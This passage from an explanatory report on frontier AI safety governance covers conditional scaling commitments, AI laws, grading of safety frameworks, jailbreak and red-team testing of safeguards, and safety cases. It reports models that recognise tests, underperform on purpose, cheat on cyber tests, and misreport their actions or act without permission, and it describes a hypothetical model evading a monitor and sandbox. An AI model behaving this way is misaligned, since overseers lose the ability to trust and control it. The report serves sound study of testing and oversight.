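On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the announcement to investors concerned the direction of the whole research programme. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because figures that confirm an acceleration arrive after the research that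 caused it, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that METR could not publish some of Anthropic's forecasts, and that the company did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected.

It is unclear which duties the announcement triggered. The policy's requirement for outside review and some of its promises about delay apply when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. A company that expects to cross it with a later model could reasonably argue that the review is not yet required. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions of interpretation.

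### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a simple pledge. The company would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. What other companies did was irrelevant. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. The current policy has three:

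- If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
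- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, or against one whose safeguards nobody outside can assess. That may be the most common situation. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, by Mathur, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the gap between leading American companies is often only a few months. With gaps that short, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that it is alone. The commitment to match careful competitors is also fragile, because it no longer applies if even one competitor has weak safeguards.

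Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that careless companies will lead the industry if careful ones fall behind, an argument also used to defend judging models by marginal risk. It adds that a company that paused alone could lose its ability to do safety research, and says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The last-resort condition covers whether the argument justifies continuing to build. The argument does provide some reason to rewrite a policy, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives outsiders false comfort.

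*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, accepts this reasoning with a reservation. GovAI would rather Anthropic be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not follow in practice. It also values the new risk reports, although these still rely mostly on Anthropic's own account. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without replacing them.

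The Future of Life Institute is much more critical. It finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers complain of a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to reverse its change. Their strongest argument is that outsiders could check whether Anthropic had kept its old pledge. If Anthropic had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, critics could have pointed to a broken promise. Under the new policy, they would first have to prove what Anthropic knew about its competitors.

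OpenAI's clause about competitors applies only once another developer has released a comparably dangerous model. Anthropic's clauses apply earlier, since what a competitor may soon do can excuse Anthropic from delaying. But OpenAI's clause lets it reduce protection, while Anthropic plans to keep its existing safeguards against known weapons whatever other developers do. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

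If every company made its caution conditional on the others', each could wait for the others to prove themselves safe. Conditional promises can work only if companies show each other their safeguards, or if someone they all trust checks them. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms each can verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that nobody has defined what would start such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

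In late 2026, Anthropic went further than its policy required. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, although he had proposed 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. The delay is evidence of caution, and it gave up time in a race measured in months, but it was voluntary, and the company could decide differently next time.

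In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would discover this in time. The promise is only as good as Anthropic's method of testing that belief, and Anthropic has not published what result would count as proof that safe development is impossible.

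### What the law requires

Most of the new AI laws require the developer to write its own safety standard, publish it and follow it. A law could instead set an outside standard, by stating how safe a model must be or by giving someone other than the developer the power to decide.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also cover models that developers use internally. The law sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe and does not require an outside audit of the safeguards.

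Breaking its framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what legally counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that promises to test every model for a specific ability before release and then skips a test has clearly broken its framework, but if it promises only "appropriate" testing, a regulator would have to show that the testing was inappropriate. A law like this therefore gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

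Companies can also keep the document that the law enforces separate from their better-known safety policy. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of the law, and it serves as the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

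thezvi takes Anthropic's two documents as proof that a developer will write one submission for the law and another "for real". There is a more charitable explanation. A company that faced fines for missing an ambitious goal might stop setting ambitious goals, so keeping them in a voluntary document could do some good. Either way, a judge who finds that a developer broke its best-known safety policy cannot assume that it broke the law, and has to compare the breach with the compliance document.

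New York came closer to setting an outside standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that rule even to a company that had followed its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act in exchange for amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The final version takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, leaves the developer to write the standard.

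The European Union goes further than either state. The safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice describes one way to meet developers' duties under the AI Act. Companies that choose to sign the Code must set criteria for acceptable risk, judge each model against them, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. SB 53 contains no such general duty to hold a model back.

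Under the Code, the company still writes the criteria for how much risk is too much, but it has to submit its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can object that the criteria are too weak. The Code also requires independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. How strict the Code is in practice will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a leading company's criteria.

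SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that private organisations licensed by the state, rather than developers themselves, judge whether safeguards are sufficient. These organisations would have set safety standards and certified developers who met them, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. But if developers could choose among several organisations, the ones with easier requirements might attract more customers, so the state would have had to supervise them all closely.

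Amodei's proposal for federal law would give outsiders the most power. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. Regulators would still need a criterion for deciding which risks are unacceptable. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed the new rules. thezvi supports both ideas but asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough, since a reluctant company could produce a thick report that met every formal requirement.

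Governments can also stop a model without any safety standard. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The case shows that a government can act quickly, but other developers can learn little from such an order about what they must do to be safe enough.

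### How outsiders grade the policies

Two groups have compared companies' commitments systematically. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and applied them to twelve companies' frameworks. They published the passages they relied on and their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

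Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. This makes it harder to argue that better policies are impossible, because at least one company has already committed to each of these practices.

The gap between the median and this combined best score was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. Companies could close much of it by adopting known arrangements, such as an executive responsible for risk and an internal audit. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies could not fix their weakness in analysing and evaluating risk by copying one another, because even the combined best score there was only 39%, and every company scored below 25% on stating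 how much risk it would accept.

The researchers also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one, even if it decides against it. Several frameworks had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear explanation, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the changes were sensible corrections or retreats from earlier commitments.

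The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers more than the frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, current harms and governance. They used public material up to 3 June and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is 4.0.

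| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Both gradings put Anthropic first, but far from the top of the scale. They are not fully independent, because both give credit for much the same kinds of written commitment. The 34% measures how much of an ideal framework Anthropic had put in writing, while the C+ averages expert opinions about a wider range of conduct. Neither can be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

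As in the institute's previous index, low marks may partly reflect a lack of published information, since the institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. High marks can make a company look safer than it is. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that a company may not do what it has documented, and that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A developer could therefore raise its score by improving its documents without improving its safeguards. Publishing nothing should still count against a company that asks others to trust its safeguards, because they have no reason to credit protection that nobody has described.

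The marks also go out of date quickly. The SaferAI study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and the institute stopped collecting evidence about five weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's C+ for its safety framework therefore does not reflect the failure that led the company to start rewriting that framework.

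## Testing whether the safeguards hold

A safeguard that looks strong in a company's policy may fail when someone attacks it. Developers and outside institutes therefore test safeguards with red teams, groups of testers who act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. A method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

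In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, proposed a standard procedure for evaluating safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers misuse by a model's users. Protections against theft and against harmful action by the model itself need separate tests. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies run on their own models.

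### Five steps, and how each can go wrong

The developer starts by stating what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks is a rule for users, so AISI recommends turning it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The developer should also specify which attackers it has in mind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who works on the attack for more than two weeks. If the requirement is as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", no test result can clearly show that the safeguards fail to meet it.

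Next, the developer describes the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards, such as refusal training, stop users from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards, such as rewards for reporting jailbreaks, keep the other two kinds working over time. An impressive list of safeguards can still have gaps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that a monitor designed for one type of request can leave other types much less protected. For example, according to a summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk by AISI's red team lead Xander Davies, breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content.

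The third step is to gather evidence, which can come from red teams, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to gather this evidence or at least assess it. Fixed sets are easy to repeat, but they test the safeguards only against known attacks. A refusal rate can also make safeguards look stronger than they are, because attackers can try again. Astra's rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the requests got through. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards hold if a red team can break the same model in an afternoon.

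AISI also asks for a plan to repeat the tests, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A good test result from January was then out of date, even if the developer had changed nothing. Outsiders can often tell that a developer has neglected this plan because its latest test is older than the current model or a well-known attack.

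Finally, the developer has to justify its claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and perhaps publishing a version without sensitive details. The weak point is the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. A developer may report a refusal rate, how many hours its red team worked and the size of its reward programme without saying how much harm it still expects.

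### From testers' effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to make that connection. Their basic idea is that safeguards slow attackers down, and that many will give up if an attack takes too long.

The developer first measures how long it takes testers to get harmful answers from the protected model. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to know, and testers try to get the model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from a model without safeguards. A curve for each tester shows how many requests they have completed after a given number of hours. Testers keep their accounts when they do something that would normally lead to a ban, but the developer adds to their time. A separate team works out how much to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

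Experts then estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Multiplying the attempts per year by the average chance of success and the harm per success gives the expected yearly harm, as in Murray and colleagues' model of cyberattacks.

The developer works this out for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm that the model adds. The test results affect only the chance of success. If an attacker spends time *t* on useful work with the model and time *E* on getting past its safeguards, then

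*chance of success with safeguards after t + E = chance of success without safeguards after t*

In an example with invented numbers, ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and they must spend two extra months getting past the safeguards for every month of useful work with the model.

| Time before the attacker gives up | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
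|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 0.2% | 5% | 1.7% |
| **Average chance** | | 0.01% | 0.51% | 0.10% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | 1 | 51 | 10 |

An attacker who persists for three months gets only one month of useful work from the protected model, so his chance falls from 1.2% to 0.1%. The safeguards reduce the deaths the model adds each year from 50 to nine. Whether nine is acceptable depends on the limit the developer or regulator has set. Most of the remaining harm comes from the one attacker in 20 who persists for a year, so adding a safeguard that only discourages impatient people would achieve little more.

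Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this model, including that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that AI affects the risk only by saving attackers time. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can correct for each by erring toward higher estimates of harm. For instance, if a powerful new AI model might attract more attackers, the developer can assume more attempts.

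They do not rank their assumptions, but the safety case depends most on another one, that real attackers need at least as much effort as the testers did. Twice as many attempts would double the harm, but a mistake about effort can wipe out the whole benefit of the safeguards. If a skilled person publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can copy it within minutes. In the example, expected deaths would then rise from ten a year to about 51, even though the original tests were accurate when the developer ran them.

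Much of the paper is therefore about making the testers as effective as possible. The developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards and pays them a bonus for success. They own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might want the model released. They can start with whichever requests they find easiest and use anything a real attacker could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. The testing continues after release. These measures make it plausible that the testers are better at breaking safeguards than a novice with $30,000, but don't show that they are better than a criminal organisation or a state. A developer worried about those attackers would need a different red team and probably a different model of the risk.

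Continued testing helps only if the developer can react in time. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to reach the limit because attackers still had work to do, so a developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would respond in time. They recommend practising this response before release. They chose the one-month figure arbitrarily and concede that a month is too long if an attacker can cause large-scale harm in days, a problem they leave open. The method therefore fits a long weapons project much better than a fast cyberattack.

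The authors call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but it can still help a developer set a target in advance. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes such targets, as thresholds for the measured strength of safeguards. A developer could work out from its risk limit how many hours of expert attack the safeguards must withstand, and hold back the model until they do.

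### What a clean run of tests can show

Sometimes the testers never get through. The result still leaves room for a failure rate above zero, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and the safeguards stop them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 3,000 attempts with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts with no failures.

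A failure rate of 0.1% may be far too high for a widely used model. If people made a million dangerous requests a year, about 1,000 would get through.

The calculation also relies on two conditions that are hard to meet. The trials must be independent, but a tester may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of the same request than from a few dozen different requests. The trials must also resemble the attacks that the safeguards will face, and real attackers look for requests that work rather than choosing them at random.

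In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI published results from trying 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

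| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

The same Gemini safeguards failed about 26 times as often when experts guided the attacks as when the attacks were random. A bound on the failure rate based on random attacks would therefore have been far too low for an expert attacker.

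For the two models that withstood the attacks, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate of the random attacks, so as many as one in 333 attacks of that kind might still work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that someone using FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the $14,000 figure a statistical lower bound, meaning the least an attacker would be likely to spend on this kind of search. A cleverer search might cost much less.

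### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. A model may refuse a dangerous request, a filter may block the answer if the model gives one, and the company may ban a customer who keeps asking. AISI links much of the recent progress against biological misuse to extra safeguards like these. A safeguard adds less protection if it fails on the same requests as the others.

Suppose a model's refusal training and a separate filter each miss 5% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 0.25% of those requests (5% × 5%) get past both.

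If a tenth of each layer's failures instead have a shared cause, 0.5% of dangerous requests get past both layers for the same reason. Each layer misses another 4.5% for reasons of its own, and both miss the same request by chance in 4.5% × 4.5%, or about 0.2%, of cases. Together, the two layers miss about 0.7% of dangerous requests, nearly three times as many as they would if all their failures were independent.

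Adding a third layer with the same miss rate would reduce the combined rate to 0.0125% if all three failed independently. If the shared failures also get past the third layer, the combined rate falls only to about 0.51%. It stays above 0.5% no matter how many layers of this kind the developer adds.

Layers are likely to fail together when they have a common origin. If a company trains its model and its filter on the same examples of dangerous requests, both may miss a kind of request that the examples leave out. Testers can check for this by measuring the layers separately and together. If each of two layers misses 500 of 10,000 requests, about 25 should get past both by chance. If 70 do, the layers share a weakness. Even this test can make the layers look stronger than they are, because a skilled attacker searches for requests that defeat all of them.

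A safeguard outside the company is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the company's own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends research on defences in society at large, including screening orders for synthetic DNA. A DNA supplier that checks its orders can still stop an attacker who has tricked an AI model into helping him.

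Separate safeguards at several companies don't protect the way several layers on one model do, because an attacker needs only one company's model to help him. If Claude Fable 5 refuses, for example, he can try Grok 4.5 instead of getting past every layer of Claude's safeguards.

### How long safeguards have held against experts

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden information obtained with them was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

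The time needed to break safeguards has increased a great deal for some models. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for biological misuse. Its experts broke the older one's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the newer one's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new method. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies and his team took about six hours to break the hacking-misuse safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

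AISI found that this progress came mainly from the effort companies put into their defences. More capable models were hardly better protected, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies reports that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

These times are short compared with a serious attack, which takes more than two weeks in Clymer and colleagues' model. Seven hours would barely delay someone with the skills of AISI's experts. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak, but the extra time helps only if the novice can't buy or copy an expert's jailbreak.

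AISI's record is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break two of the four models it tested, because the two organisations imitated different attackers. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques and assumed an attacker who makes little effort, while AISI's experts developed new methods when the known ones failed. AISI's experts can therefore break a model within a day even if it did well in FAR.AI's test.

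AISI argues that safeguards are worth having even if a determined expert can break them. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so poorly protected models with the same ability will probably appear later. Strong safeguards on today's best models give others time to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. A developer that relies on this argument should say how much time it expects to gain and who will use it.

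### Why a good result can mislead

Testers may have less time, money or computing power than the attackers they imitate. AISI showed in mid-2026 that AI agents achieve more in tests when they can use more computing power, so a test with a low limit on computing power can miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would find. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the testers' resources with those of the attackers named in the developer's requirement.

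A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. It could refuse more often than in ordinary use, or hide a dangerous ability so that the developer never adds the safeguards that ability requires. AISI wrote in its 2025 report that models can sometimes tell a test from real use and can deliberately do badly when told to, but that it had not seen a model do so unprompted.

The problem became more serious in 2026. In April, AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed test environment had worked out which organisation was running it. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its tests of cyber ability. The same month, Casper and Mindermann described behaviour that undermines human control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They call for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested.

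In their 2025 example, Clymer and colleagues dismissed the danger that a model would deceive its testers for two reasons. The model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and models did not seem able to deceive testers reliably. The first reason is still plausible for misuse, but it does not apply to harmful action by the model itself, because the concern there is the model's own goals. Testers need to check the second reason again for every new model.

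Testers have only partial remedies for models that recognise a test or deliberately underperform on it. AISI tried to detect deliberate underperformance by examining models' internal activity. This worked well on small models but was less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. Testers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. If they can't rule out that the model recognised the test, the developer should rely more on safeguards that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as a barrier between the model and the internet.

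Even an accurate test result can go out of date when the model behind the safeguards changes. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December that AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network for models to attack. The first time AISI used the test, GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the usual safeguards, so the exercise showed what the model can do but didn't test how well OpenAI protects it. But if a company puts last year's filter in front of a model this capable, each request that gets through may do far more harm, even if the filter's failure rate stays the same.

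Safeguards can change too. A company may loosen a filter because it blocks too many legitimate questions, or users may retrain a model whose weights are public. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biological models was effective but might not survive such retraining. A test report should therefore specify the exact versions of the model and safeguards, and list the changes that would require a new test.

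### What a pass and a failure prove

If a red team never gets through, testers can conclude that people with the same skill, time and money would probably also fail with similar requests to the same version of the model. They can also give an upper bound on the safeguards' failure rate or a lower bound on the cost of an attack. They can't conclude that the model is secure. FAR.AI says its own tests don't show that either, since they left out many possible attacks.

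A failed test proves more than a passed one, because one universal jailbreak is enough to refute a claim that the safeguards prevent a certain kind of misuse by attackers as capable as the testers. The weaknesses FAR.AI found were also of known types that other developers already defend against, so xAI and Google could not argue that better protection was impossible.

A safeguard can fail a test and the residual risk can still be acceptable. AISI points out that a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use. The tester also has to consider how much effort the jailbreak took, because one that produces complete instructions in ten minutes is much more worrying than one that produces a partly wrong answer after a month of expert work.

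If the developer repairs the weakness, the testers need to search for jailbreaks again with at least as much effort as before. Retrying the old jailbreak can show only that the developer has fixed that one weakness, and the first search may well have missed others. If the second search succeeds as quickly as the first, the repair has added very little protection.

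## Reviewing the developer's argument for safety

After testing its safeguards, a developer still has to argue that the results show the model is safe enough. Companies in several dangerous industries write this kind of argument down in a safety case. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and makers of cars, medical systems and tall buildings have since adopted them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. A written argument lets a reviewer challenge a particular step instead of an overall impression.

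### A small safety case, part by part

Suppose a developer wants its 400 engineers to use Heron, a hypothetical model, to write software, but worries that Heron might take harmful action on its own. The safety case begins with a top claim, the conclusion the developer wants the reviewer to accept. Here, the top claim is that Heron has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, as California's SB 53 defines the term.

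The claim covers one use under stated conditions. The engineers will use the tested version of Heron for six months, on about 100,000 tasks. Heron will have no internet connection, and a second AI system will monitor it. If any of these conditions changes, the developer has to make the argument again.

The developer then divides the top claim into sub-claims that it can support with evidence. For each sub-claim, the reviewer looks for reasons to doubt it, which safety engineers call defeaters.

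| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Heron attempts something harmful in at most 0.06% of tasks | No attempts in 5,000 test tasks | Heron may have recognised the tests |
| The monitor catches 95% of attempts | It caught 190 of 200 harmful actions that staff had planted | Heron's own attempts may be harder to spot |
| The sealed environment stops 99% of the attempts that the monitor misses | Outside experts attacked it for three weeks, and staff closed the gaps they found | Heron may find gaps that the experts missed |
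| At most one escape in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe | The judgement of the developer's staff | Nobody has tested it |

Evidence supports a claim only if someone explains the connection. Heron's 5,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.06%, but it applies to the engineers' work only if the test tasks resemble that work. Feakins and colleagues find this step missing from a published template for AI safety cases, which goes straight from test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, from the top claim down to the evidence, partly because this makes such gaps easier to see.

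Multiplying the developer's figures gives the chance of a catastrophe:

*100,000 tasks × 0.06% × 5% × 1% × 0.1% = 0.00003*

This is about one in 33,000. The developer concludes that Heron is safe enough for this use.

### How a reviewer attacks it

A sensible reviewer starts with the last figure, because it has the least evidence behind it and lowers the risk estimate the most. Without it, the developer has shown only that the chance of an escape is about 3%. If one escape in 100 led to a catastrophe, instead of one in 1,000, the risk would be about one in 3,300, three times the limit.

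The reviewer can also work out how large an error would invalidate the argument. The calculated risk is about a third of the limit, so the actual risk would exceed the limit if the monitor missed more than one attempt in six, rather than the one in 20 used in the calculation. The miss rate could easily be that high if the staff who planted the harmful actions made them too obvious. The reviewer should ask a separate team to plant less obvious ones.

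The conditions may also have changed since the developer wrote the case. If one group of engineers has connected Heron to the internet to save time, the sealed environment no longer protects against what Heron does there. Without that protection, the calculated risk rises to one in 330, or 30 times the limit, even though every test result is still accurate.

The hardest problem to find is a danger that the developer never thought of. Suppose the engineers also use Heron to write training material for the next model. Heron could pass on its faults without leaving the sealed environment, and the calculation doesn't include that risk. A reviewer is more likely to notice this omission by asking the engineers how they use Heron than by checking the arithmetic.

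These attacks show that the developer has not yet justified its conclusion, not that Heron is dangerous. The developer can respond with more evidence, better safeguards, or a narrower claim. For example, if the engineers gave Heron only 10,000 tasks, the calculated risk would fall to one in 330,000, and the argument could still hold even if it contained a much larger mistake.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

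Heron's safety case covers a finished model, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while still in testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, therefore asks for a structured safety document before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues.

The Indian Express describes the technical measures. Developers should clean up the training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them. They should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set the levels of recognition that would block further progress. They should use versions of the model in training to attack their own sealed environments, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. A live monitoring system should alert an on-call employee and be able to pause the run automatically.

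OpenAI also wants several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the document, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run should cover its safety. That gives them a personal reason to find faults early, though their reviews presumably also cover whether they finish the model on time. Another guideline, which would help with the fault in Heron's case, is that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects.

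OpenAI says its safety cases are less rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power because each level of AI capability brings new kinds of complexity. An engineer certifying a new aircraft can rely on extensive knowledge of older ones, but an AI developer has less to rely on if the new model can do things that no earlier model could. Until AI safety cases are as rigorous as those in the other industries, the developer needs a wider margin between the estimated risk and the limit.

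thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that full use of the guidelines would put OpenAI miles ahead of current practice, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the reliance on lists of known risks, which protect against nothing that the authors failed to list. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, since the number of attempts is the first thing a reviewer of Heron would want to know.

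The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. These reviews can have consequences. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without the user's permission. However, the reviewers named in OpenAI's account are all insiders, either company staff or members of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

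### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published several long arguments about the risk from its models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025 and addressed misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

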